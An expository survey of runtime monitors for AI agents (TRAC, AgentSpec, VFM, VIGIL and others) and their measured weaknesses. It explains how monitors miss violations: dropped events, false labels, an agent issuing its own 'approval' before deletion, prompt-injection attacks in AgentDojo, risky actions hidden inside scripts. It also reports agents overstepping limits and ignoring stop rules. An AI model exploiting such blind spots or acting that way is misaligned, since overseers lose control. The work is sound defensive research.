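Both traces produce the same view but need different answers, so any monitor that reads this view must get at least one wrong. Ferrando tested the case with an agent that obtained approvals through a local tool and sent reports through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. The test paths contained eight requests to send a report, six of them unsafe. With the task identifier in place, the monitors blocked all six and released the two safe reports. With the identifier erased, they released one unsafe report, which was on B but followed an approval for A.

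In another version, the monitor received only the MCP events. The approvals happened locally and never reached it, so it blocked all eight reports, including the two legitimate ones. Missing information can cause missed violations or false alarms, depending on what the monitor does when it lacks evidence. Eight constructed requests cannot show how often either happens in practice, but they do show that a monitor with the right formula can still fail if it doesn't receive the events it needs.

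Discarding events can also change what a formula means. One of Ferrando's rules requires approval within the last six steps, and the monitor counts only the steps it receives. Suppose ten events have passed since the approval and seven of them were diagnostic readings. The approval is too old if the monitor receives everything, but only three steps old if a filter has removed the diagnostics to save computing time. The operator X ("next") has the same weakness, because it refers to the next event the monitor receives.

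A monitor's view can omit details and still be sufficient if a trusted component summarises them. The monitor can receive "approved = true" instead of the credential behind it, provided that the component checking credentials is right. In one of Ferrando's test runs, a report contained a secret, but the summary passed to the temporal monitor marked the report as clean, so the temporal monitor let it through. A separate monitor that read the report's text caught the secret.

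### A language model for the facts, a formula for their order

Plenty of facts have no keyword or database field behind them. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that must greet each customer warmly before anything else. A language model can judge whether a greeting was warm, so a developer might simply hand a model the whole log and the list of rules and ask for the violations. Alamdari and colleagues divide the work instead. In their method, Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance (TRAC), a language model can supply the labels, and progression, which rewrites the formula after each event, checks their order. The base algorithm repeats these steps:

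1. The agent receives an input and produces an output.
2. The labelling function reads the history and returns the facts that now hold.
3. Progression rewrites the remaining formula using those facts.
4. If the formula has changed, TRAC saves the step, its facts and the new formula as evidence.
5. TRAC returns "violated" if the formula has become false, "satisfied" if it has become true, and "undecided" otherwise.

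The saved evidence, which the paper calls a witness, shows an operator which steps led to a verdict. If the shop's monitor reported a premature deletion, the operator could check whether the command at that step deleted anything.

TRAC's soundness theorem guarantees that no continuation of the run can overturn a verdict of "violated" or "satisfied", provided the labelling function never assigns a wrong fact or omits a relevant one. Under that assumption, the result follows from the soundness of progression, so all the uncertainty about natural language remains in the labels. Soundness does not guarantee the earliest possible verdict, since progression can leave an unsatisfiable formula unresolved. Because one wrong label can fix a verdict for the rest of the run, the experiments used a variant that restarts a rule after each final verdict.

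Alamdari and colleagues compared this variant with LLM judges in three text-based simulations. In IPC-Trucks, agents planned deliveries of 20 packages under 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1. In TextWorld they cooked a meal under four rules, one of which required them to examine each item immediately after taking it. In ScienceWorld they used a thermometer under five rules, including one to measure a substance's temperature before putting it in a box. The agents knew the rules but sometimes broke them, and each auditing method then had to find the violations in the logs:

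- A judge received the log and the rules in plain English.
- A judge also received one to three examples of compliance and violation for each rule.
- A judge received those examples and, for every step, a perfect list of the facts that held.
- TRAC received its facts from a language model.

The researchers scored each method over 40 runs with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A monitor with 80% recall and 40% precision has an F1 score of 53%. TRAC scored highest in all three simulations, and with a small model as its labeller it matched or beat much larger models working as judges. Perfect labels did not reliably improve the judges' scores, which suggests that the judges' main difficulty was keeping track of order rather than recognising individual events.

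The scoring favours TRAC somewhat. Alamdari and colleagues used TRAC's output on labels from hand-written code as the ground truth, so TRAC could lose points only through labelling errors. This also meant that TRAC's convention of restarting after a violation counted as correct. Under a rule that a truck may load a package at most once, the monitor flags the second loading, restarts, and treats a third loading as the first. A judge that flagged the third loading would lose points, even though that is a reasonable reading of the rule.

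The accuracy of the labels themselves differed more between simulations than between models:

| Labelling model | IPC-Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

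In IPC-Trucks, a model with 7 billion parameters did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The labelling prompt contained the text of one action and a list of facts, but several of the truck rules depend on whether a storage area is free, and "Load package 4 into area 2" does not reveal whether area 1 is empty. If this missing context is why neither model did better, the remedy would be to give the labeller the earlier steps rather than to replace the model.

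### Distance between events and number of rules

Alamdari and colleagues also ran the judges on artificial traces to test how well they track the order of events when the events are trivial to recognise. Each step was a sentence about a random animal, shape, colour and number. The simple rule was F (A ∧ X F B), meaning that A happens at some point and B happens at some later step. The complex rule was a tree of 16 alternative sequences, all ending in the same event. Half of the traces satisfied their rule, so guessing would be right half the time.

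The first test varied the number of steps between A and B from 1 to 1,000. On the simple rule, smaller models began to lose accuracy at a gap of about 10 steps and ended up near chance, while the strongest models stayed accurate. On the complex rule, the strongest models also lost accuracy. The gap doesn't affect a progression monitor, because after A its remaining formula is F B however many steps pass before B.

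In a second test, the models had to give verdicts on between 1 and 20 rules at once. On 500-step traces with simple rules, the smaller models became noticeably less accurate as rules were added. On 1,000-step traces with complex rules, accuracy fell for the strongest models too. Adding irrelevant detail to each step had a similar effect. Neither more precise wording nor adding the LTL formula to the prompt reliably helped.

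These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones probably stay accurate over longer distances. The judges also had no tools, and one that could write and run a short program might build its own monitor. But the same weakness appears in somewhat newer models on realistic logs. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their bounds, compared the verdicts of Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with the majority label from three people on each of 200 sampled cases. The models agreed well with people on whether an agent had respected limits on reading files, altering its environment and using resources. They struggled to judge whether it had followed its instructions, which required them to track every action across a long log.

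### How labelling errors accumulate

TRAC's theorem requires every label in a run to be correct, which becomes unlikely as runs get longer. If a labeller has a 98% chance of being right at each step and its errors are independent, it labels all the steps of a 50-step run correctly with probability 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

| Accuracy per step | All 10 steps right | All 50 steps right | All 200 steps right |
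|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Reported accuracies usually refer to single facts, but a step may involve several, so they can overstate how often a whole step is correct. If a step involves ten independent facts and accuracy on each is 98%, the chance that all ten are correct is only about 82%.

Many wrong labels don't change the monitor's verdict, and the formula determines which ones do. Suppose the rule G ¬edit forbids edits to the tests folder, and the labeller mistakes 2% of harmless steps for such edits. The monitor then raises a false alarm in 64% of clean 50-step runs, because one mistake is enough to trigger it. If the labeller also misses 2% of real edits, the monitor still catches at least 98% of the runs that contain one.

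For the deletion rule, falsely reporting an approval is more harmful than missing one. Suppose the agent deletes a record at step 21 and nobody has approved. If the labeller has a 2% chance of wrongly reporting "approve" at each of the 20 earlier steps, and makes no other mistakes, the chance of at least one false approval before the deletion is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, and the monitor then misses the violation. If instead the labeller overlooks 2% of genuine approvals, only about 2% of properly approved deletions cause a false alarm. It would be better for the shop to take "approve" from a button that a manager presses, and use the language model only for facts where an occasional mistake does less harm.

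The table assumes that labelling errors are independent, which may not be true. A labeller that always misreads one tool will be wrong in every run that uses the tool and may be right in all the others. Fewer runs may then contain an error than the table predicts, but running the same labeller several times and taking a vote will not remove those errors.

### Recorded attacks and missing approvals

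*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* applies a labelling function to recorded runs from existing security benchmarks, whose logs were not designed for monitoring. AgentDojo tests agents with instructions that an attacker has hidden in material such as emails. STAC consists of 483 chains of tool calls in which each call looks harmless on its own but the last step is harmful.

The monitor used five general rules, each requiring an approval before a certain type of action: destroying data, switching off a protection, committing money, sending information out, or operating and configuring something. The labelling function matched keywords in tool names. A name containing "delete" or "purge" marked a destructive action, and one containing "confirm" or "consent" marked an approval. In one STAC chain, the agent called `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The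 first two calls matched no keywords, so the monitor received only an approval followed by a destructive action, and it raised no alarm. This was a miss, because every STAC chain is an attack. The agent had made the "approval" call itself, which is the same defect that Kekatos and colleagues found in their medical-evacuation rules.

| Recorded runs | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,931 | 1,354 (70.1%) |
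| AgentDojo, benign runs of GPT-4o | 123 | 36 (29.3%) |
| STAC attack chains | 483 | 347 (71.8%) |

MonPoly, its formally verified version and DejaVu all flagged 347 chains on STAC, so they almost certainly evaluated the formula correctly. But all three engines read the same labels, so any mistake in the labels would have affected all three results.

A 29.3% false-positive rate is too high for a monitor that blocks actions. If 10 of every 1,000 runs were successful attacks, these rates would give about 7 true alarms and 290 false ones, a precision of roughly 2%. The study recommends the general rules only for choosing which runs people should review.

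The false alarms come mainly from information missing from the logs. The monitor raises an alarm when destructive(a) ∧ ¬P approved(a) holds, where P means "at some point in the past". None of the AgentDojo runs contains an explicit approval, so P approved(a) is always false and the expression reduces to destructive(a). The other four rules reduce in the same way, so the monitor checks only the type of action, not what happened before it, and a keyword filter would return the same verdicts. STAC has nearly the same problem, since only 6 of its 483 chains contain explicit approvals. Neither benchmark records timestamps, so a rule such as "approval within the past 24 hours" cannot be evaluated on them.

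A check on action type works badly when legitimate tasks use the same actions as attacks. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of benign runs, because customers ask a banking agent to move money. In the travel tasks, where such actions are rarer, the rules flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of benign runs.

Better labels would not have solved this. The keyword list gave the same main label as hand labelling for 47 of 54 tool names. Substituting the hand-made labels raised detection on AgentDojo from 70.1% to 79.9%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 29.3% to 43.9%. With approvals missing, a labeller that recognises more risky actions also recognises more legitimate ones.

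The keyword list also caused a repeated error. It included "ack" to catch tools for acknowledging a request, but "slack" contains the same three letters, so `invite_user_to_slack` and `remove_user_from_slack` counted as approvals and stopped every later rule in the run from firing. These two tools accounted for 595 calls. Fixing the list, including a related mistake with tools that only read records, raised overall detection from 61.6% to 70.1%.

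AgentDojo runs contain no approvals because each has exactly one user message, which sets the task at the start. For comparison, the researchers looked at τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks whose policy requires agents to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. The user gave explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, compared with 0.6% of STAC chains. A monitor could check approval rules on τ-bench, but the benchmark has no labelled attacks on which to measure detection.

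A temporal rule helped when the logs contained useful history. The rule flagged a bank transfer only if the recipient's account had not appeared earlier in a sender or recipient field. Compared with flagging every transfer, it cut the false-positive rate on GPT-4o's banking runs from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-positive rates come from only 25 benign runs, but across 700 benign banking runs from many models, the rule removed 75 alarms and added none. A monitor that relies on history this way needs records that the agent's inputs cannot alter.

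### How early the alarms came

An alarm can help prevent harm only if it comes in time. On the successful AgentDojo attacks, the general rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of cases, at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. When the alarm came early, the median lead was one tool call, the mean was 2.19 and the longest was 13. On STAC, the alarm came early in only 11.8% of all chains and at the last step in 61.5%, as one would expect from attacks that keep every step before the last one harmless.

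The AgentDojo figure probably overstates how much warning the rules give. The rules react to types of action, and an attacked agent is often also doing the user's legitimate task. If the agent sends an email for the user and then makes a fraudulent transfer, the email sets off the alarm and the run counts as an early detection, even though an operator who checked the alarm would find a harmless email.

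Some harm leaves no sign in the sequence of actions. The study also replayed 571 records from R-Judge, a benchmark that includes unsafe advice, misinformation and leaks of private information. The five rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, a difference too small to be of much use. A labelling function for these cases has to judge what a message means, which again requires a language model that can make errors.

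For harm that depends on the order of actions, the study proposes that every event carry twelve fields, including the time, the actor, the object, the recipient, an identifier for the approval, and the state before and after. The shop could record most of these whenever its agent calls a tool, but the approval field stays empty if the agent never has to ask for approval.

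## Localized monitors, each checking one condition in one place

The shop's developer now has several rules for the coding agent. It must leave the tests folder alone, get a person's approval before deleting anything, and answer every customer's request in time. The developer can check these rules with localized monitors, each confined to one context, one kind of action, one component or one rule. A localized monitor reads only the part of the trace that concerns it, and its alarm identifies the condition that failed. A single monitor for all the rules would have to read everything the agent does, and its automaton could grow very large as the combined formula got longer. However, a localized monitor that examines one step at a time will miss a violation made up of several steps that are each acceptable.

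### Rules that apply only near water

WiseML, an early framework for reinforcement-learning agents, limits each monitor to a particular context. Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues (2019, *A runtime monitoring framework to enforce invariants on reinforcement learning agents*) tested it in a gridworld, a simulated floor of square cells. The agent had to cross two rooms to reach a goal. It drowned if it entered a cell with water, and it could not see the hazards in the second room until it pressed a light switch beside the door.

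Each WiseML monitor has a context, such as "there is water nearby", and a condition, such as "the agent does not step into water". The condition can depend on the action the agent has just proposed, so the monitor can stop that action before it happens. A component called the meta-monitor activates each monitor when its context holds. The monitor then checks its condition, reports "respected" or "violated", and becomes idle again.

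In the paper, the water rule is near_water → G ¬step_into_water. Evaluated over a whole trace, this formula constrains only runs that begin near water. But the monitor resets after each check, so it enforces a rule closer to G (near_water → ¬step_into_water).

Mallozzi and colleagues wrote five rules. One kept the agent out of the water, and two required the light to be on when the agent could see the switch or was about to enter a room. The last two required the agent to press the switch if the light was off and to open a door if it was closed. If the agent proposed a different action, WiseML pressed the switch or opened the door instead. WiseML also reduced the reward slightly for each attempted violation, so the agent could learn from actions that never took effect.

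The researchers generated 30 random worlds of each size and trained the agent ten times in each, with and without WiseML. The last column counts only the runs in which the agent learned the task.

| Grid size | Runs that learned the task, with WiseML | Without WiseML | Average drownings per run without WiseML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 96% | 78% | 4,484 |
| 9 × 9 | 91% | 48% | 8,302 |
| 11 × 11 | 81% | 33% | 5,970 |
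| 13 × 13 | 55% | 9% | 2,664 |
| 15 × 15 | 66% | 2% | 3,053 |

With WiseML the agent never drowned, but the design almost guaranteed this because the monitors received perfect information about where the water was. Some of the improvement in learning probably came from a programmer's knowledge of the solution. Mallozzi and colleagues describe their rules as unrelated to the agent's task, but the agent needed the light and the open door to reach the goal, and two of the rules supplied them. The researchers used WiseML only during training, so the results don't show how the monitors would perform with a fully trained agent.

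### Before the agent pours

A monitor can also wait for one kind of action. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language for such rules. This one protects a house from a robot with a full mug:

```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

Suppose a user tells the robot to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The robot plans to find the mug, fill it, pick it up, find the laptop and pour. The first four steps do not match the trigger, so the rule does nothing. Before the robot pours, AgentSpec runs the check, which looks up the target in a list of things that are allowed to get wet. The exclamation mark means "not", so the check is true for a laptop, which is not on the list, and AgentSpec stops the robot. For a houseplant, the check is false and the robot pours.

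Instead of stopping the agent, a rule can require the user's confirmation, prompt the language model to reconsider its plan, or carry out a substitute action. A change in the surroundings can also trigger a rule. For example, one driving rule resets the car's following, yielding and overtaking distances when the vehicle ahead is less than 10 metres away.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent:

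- **Code.** The researchers gave an agent 750 risky instructions of 25 types, and it tried to run a program in 422 cases. AgentSpec flagged 333 of these programs. In two of the categories, with 58 programs between them, it flagged nothing because the agent had not written the flaw that the instruction asked for. Without those categories, AgentSpec flagged 91%. When the researchers inspected the flagged programs, they judged 58 of the 333 harmless.
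- **Household robot.** Without AgentSpec, a simulated robot carried out hazardous tasks in nine of ten categories, including 79% of those that involved breaking or dropping things. With AgentSpec it carried out none. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.
- **Driving.** The rules prevented violations in all eight scenarios in which the unmonitored car had broken a traffic law or failed to finish its journey.

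Checking a rule took one to three milliseconds, while an agent took about ten seconds or more to complete a task. The pouring rule alone covered 96 of the household hazards. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested them on. The results are therefore good evidence that the language can express such rules, but weaker evidence that a developer would think of the right ones in advance.

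Rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1, give some idea of how well rules work when their author has less information. For the household robot, they had 95.6% precision and 71.0% recall. One rule banned pouring altogether, which would also have stopped the robot from watering a plant. Another failed to flag heating a kettle full of wine as dangerous. The driving rules worked in five of the eight scenarios, partly by making the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres.

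### When to trust the camera

Robots and vehicles often depend on one learned component whose mistakes are hard to see from its output. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing neural network that helps an aircraft taxi along a runway. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline using images from a wing-mounted camera, and a controller steers by that estimate. A monitor that enforced "stay within 2.5 metres of the centreline" by reading the same estimate would be wrong whenever TaxiNet was.

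Torfah and colleagues instead built a monitor that decides whether TaxiNet can be trusted in the present conditions. It uses neither the camera image nor TaxiNet's estimate. Its inputs are facts such as the weather and the time of day, which an aircraft can obtain in other ways. The researchers built it in three steps:

1. They simulated 500 taxiing runs in varied conditions, with TaxiNet in control.
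2. They labelled each short stretch of a run according to whether the aircraft met the centreline requirement in at least eight of ten time steps, starting five steps later.
3. They trained a decision tree, a series of simple yes-or-no tests, to predict this label from the conditions. They weighted its errors so that it would raise extra false alarms rather than miss dangerous situations.

The first tree raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft cast a shadow that caused errors in TaxiNet. The network's training data probably included few such images. But the aircraft still left the centreline near the markers 1,000 feet down the runway, where long skid marks covered the painted line. The monitor's inputs were insufficient because they couldn't distinguish a stretch of runway with skid marks from a clean one.

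A second monitor also received as input whether skid marks had been present over the last ten steps. After ten steps on a marked stretch, it switched to a safe controller until the aircraft was back at the centre, then returned control to TaxiNet. The simulator supplied the skid-mark input directly, but a real aircraft would need a runway map or a reliable sensor. The safe controller was only a stand-in for a human pilot. The paper illustrates its monitors with individual runs and gives no error rates, so it is better evidence for the method than for these particular trees.

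An alarm from a component monitor means only that the aircraft often went wrong in similar circumstances. TaxiNet might have worked correctly, and nothing has broken a condition yet, whereas an alarm on the tests-folder rule means that the agent has already broken the rule.

### One verdict for every rule

Some agents have far more rules than a developer could turn into triggers and checks. Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* that New York City's MyCity chatbot was subject to more than 2,000 rules. An LLM judge tends to become less accurate as it is given more rules at once. Asking it about each rule separately avoids this but normally takes much longer.

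The Verifier Foundation Model (VFM) processes the conversation once and reuses the result for every rule. Each rule is a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?" The tokens of one question can draw on the conversation but not on any other question, so the verdict on a rule is the same whether the VFM checks it alone or alongside 999 others. On a conversation of about 4,000 tokens, a 4-billion-parameter version checked 1,000 rules in 1.81 seconds on a single H100 graphics processor. An LLM judge of the same size, which also processed the conversation only once, took about 6.8 seconds.

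The possible verdicts are "yes", "no" and "not applicable". Pitis and colleagues trained the VFM further for each kind of task and then measured how well it found violations:

| Test | Precision | Recall | Violations passed as satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic conversations, rules from familiar regulations | 83.8% | 87.4% | 5.6% |
| Synthetic conversations, including rules from new regulations | 76.7% | 73.0% | 11.1% |
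| Real calls about insurance benefits | 82.4% | 75.1% | 19.4% |
| Dialogues from DynaBench, a benchmark of user-written rules | 83.1% | 94.9% | 5.1% |

On the familiar regulations, the VFM found more violations than GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, at similar precision, but GPT-5.4 did slightly better on the new ones. The most worrying result came from the real calls, where the VFM judged the regulation satisfied in almost a fifth of the violations, most of the time with at least 90% confidence. It caught at least one violation in 84.7% of the calls that contained any, and human review of the least certain 30% of calls raised this figure only to 87.4%.

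In the first three tests, the VFM marked the remaining missed violations "not applicable". It gives that verdict both when a rule does not apply and when the record is insufficient to determine whether the rule was followed, so an operator who ignores "not applicable" verdicts will miss the undetermined cases.

Separate verdicts also help identify the broken rule. Each failing DynaBench dialogue breaks exactly one rule, out of about 14 on average. The VFM ranked that rule first in 97.6% of failing dialogues and among the top three in all of them. The researchers then passed the three top-ranked rules to a larger judge, Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters. This combination had an F1 score of 0.946, compared with 0.922 when Gemma received every rule and 0.675 when it received three random ones. The ranking was less accurate on the insurance calls with several violations, where the top-ranked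 rule had been broken in only 68% of calls, mostly because a rule that did not apply could rank first.

Someone still has to split compound rules into simple questions. The rule "When the user asks X, do Y and otherwise refuse" needs one question for each case. In a test with an earlier version of the VFM, replacing the separate questions with one question per rule lowered F1 from 0.850 to 0.727. If the translation into questions distorts or omits a rule, the monitor can't usefully check that rule. Pitis and colleagues recommend the VFM for monitoring and for choosing cases to escalate, but not as the only means of enforcement.

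### The motion estimate that nobody checked

All of these monitors can miss a violation that consists of the relation between two steps. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, give an example based on a recorded agent run. The agent processes video from a car's camera to mark which objects are moving, and the car's planner uses the result. The car is moving too, so the agent first estimates the camera's own motion and corrects for it. The agent has four rules:

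- It must sample the video at six frames per second.
- It must validate the final output before handing it over.
- It must produce the mask of moving objects only after correcting for the camera's motion.
- It must validate any intermediate result that requires validation before using it.

In the recorded run, the agent sampled at the right rate, estimated the motion, used the estimate to align the frames, and produced and validated the mask. Every call was well formed, and the run satisfied the first three rules. But the agent never validated the motion estimate, which Li and colleagues call M. If M is wrong, the mask may mark a pedestrian as background and still have the correct file format.

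No set of monitors that each check a single call can enforce the fourth rule exactly, because the call that uses M is identical whether or not the agent validated M first.

A monitor with memory can distinguish the two cases. The fourth rule is G ∀x ((needs_validation(x) ∧ use(x)) → P validated(x)), where P again means "at some point in the past". It has the same structure as the shop's rule that someone must have approved a record before the agent deletes it, so a first-order monitor such as MonPoly could check it too. Li and colleagues' system, VIGIL, adds a way to turn rules in ordinary language into such checks. The rules come from skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that an agent can load for a particular kind of task.

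VIGIL first converts each call into an event with an action, named arguments, an output and a status. Claude Opus 4.6 then translates the skill's rules into a policy language with forms such as "A never happens", "A only after B" and "every A leads to B". The translation may use only actions, argument names and values that occur in the trace, and ordinary code rejects any statement that breaks this restriction. The language model doesn't help decide whether the run broke a rule.

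A constraint solver makes that decision. This is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. VIGIL gives it the recorded facts and one condition for each event. Suppose the fifth event, e₅, aligns the frames using M. Its condition is

align(e₅) → ⋁ (validate(e′) ∧ target(e′) = input(e₅)), for all events e′ before e₅.

In words, if e₅ aligns frames, some earlier event must have validated the same object that e₅ uses. In the record, e₅ aligned frames with M as its input. The only validation came later and concerned the mask, so every option on the right is false, and the condition contradicts the facts. The solver can return a smallest set of conditions that causes the contradiction. Here that set contains only the condition on e₅, so VIGIL identifies e₅ as the offending call and can block it before it runs.

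The check treats the record as complete, so if no validation of M appears, it counts M as not validated. Rules of the form "every A leads to B" can be checked only after the run ends, because B may still occur before then.

### How much the wider view gained

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. They compared it with AgentSpec, Progent (which turns a policy into a list of permitted calls), and Claude Opus 4.6 as an LLM judge that read the whole trace.

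| System | Violations found (of 72) | Good runs flagged (of 80) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| LLM judge | 48 | 5 | 66.7% | 90.6% |
| Progent | 40 | 47 | 55.6% | 46.0% |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 | 47.2% | 73.9% |

The test favors VIGIL in two ways. The researchers kept a violating run only if they could identify both the broken rule and the responsible events from the trace, which excludes violations that a trace-based monitor could not find. They also gave AgentSpec no memory of earlier events. AgentSpec's checks are ordinary program functions that can receive the run so far, so a developer could write a check that searches the run for a validation of M. The comparison therefore measures how much a monitor loses by judging each action separately, more than the limits of the AgentSpec software.

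Localized monitors lose little accuracy when violations can be detected from single actions. On SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of household hazards, VIGIL had an F1 score of 96.3% and AgentSpec 96.0%. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden instructions, VIGIL scored 94.2% and AgentSpec 91.9%. A team would therefore gain little from VIGIL if all its rules can be checked one action at a time, as "never edit this folder" can.

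Almost half of the test runs contained a violation. If only 10 of every 1,000 runs did, VIGIL's precision would be roughly 9% at the same recall and false-positive rate.

Some errors came from the translation. One skill restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the generated rule dropped the word "bulk" and flagged an agent that had moved a single event. Misses came from actions hidden inside scripts. In one run, a script called `secure_archive.py` wrote an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file without the integrity check that the rules required, but VIGIL's record contained only the call to the script. Recall fell to 63.9% when the researchers removed the call arguments from the events.

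Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 executions of published skills from companies such as NVIDIA, Databricks and Microsoft, with harmless stand-ins for external programs. It raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them as violations. They don't report how many violations VIGIL missed.

In some of these cases the agent ignored a written rule. Under a Databricks skill, agents must stop if the company's command-line program is missing or out of date, but one agent continued after its version check failed. Other cases came from gaps in the skills. An agent using NVIDIA's skills repeatedly resubmitted failed jobs to expensive processors because no skill limited the number of retries, which NVIDIA acknowledged as a real cost problem. A set of software-testing skills didn't cover how two of its tools had to be configured together, so the researchers derived a rule from one tool's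 documentation. The agent broke this rule, which was not in the skills. These last two cases are closer to departures from intended behaviour than to violations of a specification that the agent had received.

### Two monitors on one agent

Small monitors can also catch violations that other monitors miss. In an experiment with AgenticRV, Ferrando attached two monitors to the incident-response workflow and then removed them in turn. A temporal monitor required recent approval and a recent checkpoint before any repair, and rejected reports labelled secret. A second monitor read only the text and destination of each report, and rejected reports with unapproved destinations or text containing a particular marker for secret keys. AgenticRV blocked an action if either monitor rejected it.

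| Active monitors | Unsafe requests carried out (of 6) | Safe requests blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Temporal monitor only | 2 | 0 |
| Report monitor only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The temporal monitor missed a report to an unapproved destination and a secret report with the wrong label. The report monitor missed one repair without approval and another whose approval was too old. Both monitors caught the other two unsafe requests, so together they missed none of the six. Ferrando constructed the requests to show why each monitor was needed, so this result does not estimate how often such a pair would fail. The experiment shows that monitors with different inputs and different kinds of verdict can control one agent together, provided every risky action has to pass through them.

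Adding eight monitors to a tool that had none slowed each call by only about 0.9 milliseconds, although these were trivial monitors that returned a result immediately.

This arrangement works because each monitor can observe everything its condition depends on. In *Runtime Verification with Rational Multi-Monitors*, Catta, Ferrando and Malvone consider monitors whose conditions depend on facts that only another monitor can observe. In their smart-home example, a monitor running on a kitchen camera must check that the gas valve is never open while the residents sleep. It can observe the valve, but only a second monitor, which uses motion sensors, can detect whether the residents are asleep.

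An ordinary monitor treats any fact it cannot observe as false. In one run, the gas valve was open while the residents slept, but the kitchen monitor treated "asleep" as false and stayed undecided. In another, the motion monitor had to check that the machine made coffee when the residents got up and went to the bathroom. It reported a violation because it could not observe that the machine had made coffee. A monitor can avoid such errors by treating unobserved facts as unknown, but then it often reaches no verdict.

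Catta and colleagues let the monitors exchange facts. Each monitor can communicate only a limited amount and shares a fact only if it receives a useful one in return. A central program looks for a set of exchanges that works for all of them. With sharing, the kitchen monitor received the fact that the residents were asleep and correctly reported the violation, and the motion monitor withdrew its false alarm. Of 10,000 randomly generated formulas, the monitors could evaluate 9,020 with sharing and 5,760 without it.

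Random formulas may not resemble the rules people write, so the improvement might not be the same size in real homes. The requirement to trade is also debatable when one owner runs all the monitors. A monitor with nothing useful to trade may not receive a fact it needs, even though sending it would add almost no overhead. For the coding agent, the shop could send the approval events to every monitor that needs them.

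### Fifty monitors and one good run

Each additional monitor can add false alarms. Suppose the shop uses 50 monitors, each of which wrongly flags 0.2% of good runs, and their errors are independent. A good run passes all of them with probability 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.905, so the shop will wrongly flag about 9.5% of its good runs.

| Number of monitors | Each wrong on 0.02% of good runs | Each wrong on 0.2% | Each wrong on 1% |
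|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.5% |
| 200 | 3.9% | 33.0% | 86.6% |
| 1,000 | 18.1% | 86.5% | Over 99.9% |

To keep the total false alarm rate at 1% with 50 monitors, the shop needs each monitor to raise a false alarm on only about 0.02% of good runs. Confirming such a low rate takes a lot of data, since a monitor that meets it exactly will raise on average one false alarm in 5,000 good runs.

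The errors may not be independent. If many monitors rely on the same labelling function, one wrong label can set off several of them in the same run, so the false alarms are concentrated in fewer runs. However the errors are related, the share of runs with at least one false alarm must be between 0.2% and 50 × 0.2% = 10%, and independent errors put it close to the upper limit.

The same arithmetic applies to the VFM, which fails a dialogue if any verdict is a violation. Pitis and colleagues point out that, because the verdicts do not influence one another, adding rules cannot hide an existing violation and can only add chances of a false alarm. On DynaBench, recall stayed at 91.5% or higher regardless of how many rules a dialogue had. One way to remove false alarms is to pass the most suspicious rules to a slower, more accurate judge, though the judge may also dismiss some real violations.

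Limiting monitors to certain contexts or action types also reduces false alarms, because an inactive monitor can't raise one. If only five of the shop's 50 monitors are active in a typical run, the shop will wrongly flag about 1% of good runs instead of 9.5%. This doesn't help with rules that apply to every message, such as rules about tone or privacy. For those, the shop has to make each monitor more accurate or accept that people will spend time reviewing good runs.

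## Predicting a violation before it happens

A monitor compiled from a formula treats every continuation as possible, however unlikely, so it reports a violation of a no-collision rule only when a collision happens. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The robot puts a pot on to boil and is then asked to do something else, such as fetch a package from the porch. Nine minutes later, it has not broken the rule but may no longer have time to get back.

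A predictive monitor estimates how likely a violation is in the near future. Alamdari and colleagues define it as a program that reads the trace so far, h, and returns the probability that a chosen pattern of verdicts will appear within the next k steps. If the pattern is "at least one violation", this is

r_k(h) = Pr(a violation occurs within the next k steps, given h).

The monitor raises an alarm when r_k(h) passes a threshold. A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. (The early alarms in the AgentDojo replay came from rules that only reacted to risky types of action, so they were not forecasts of this kind.) Estimating r_k(h) requires some model of what the agent and its surroundings will do next, and the methods below differ mainly in where they get this model.

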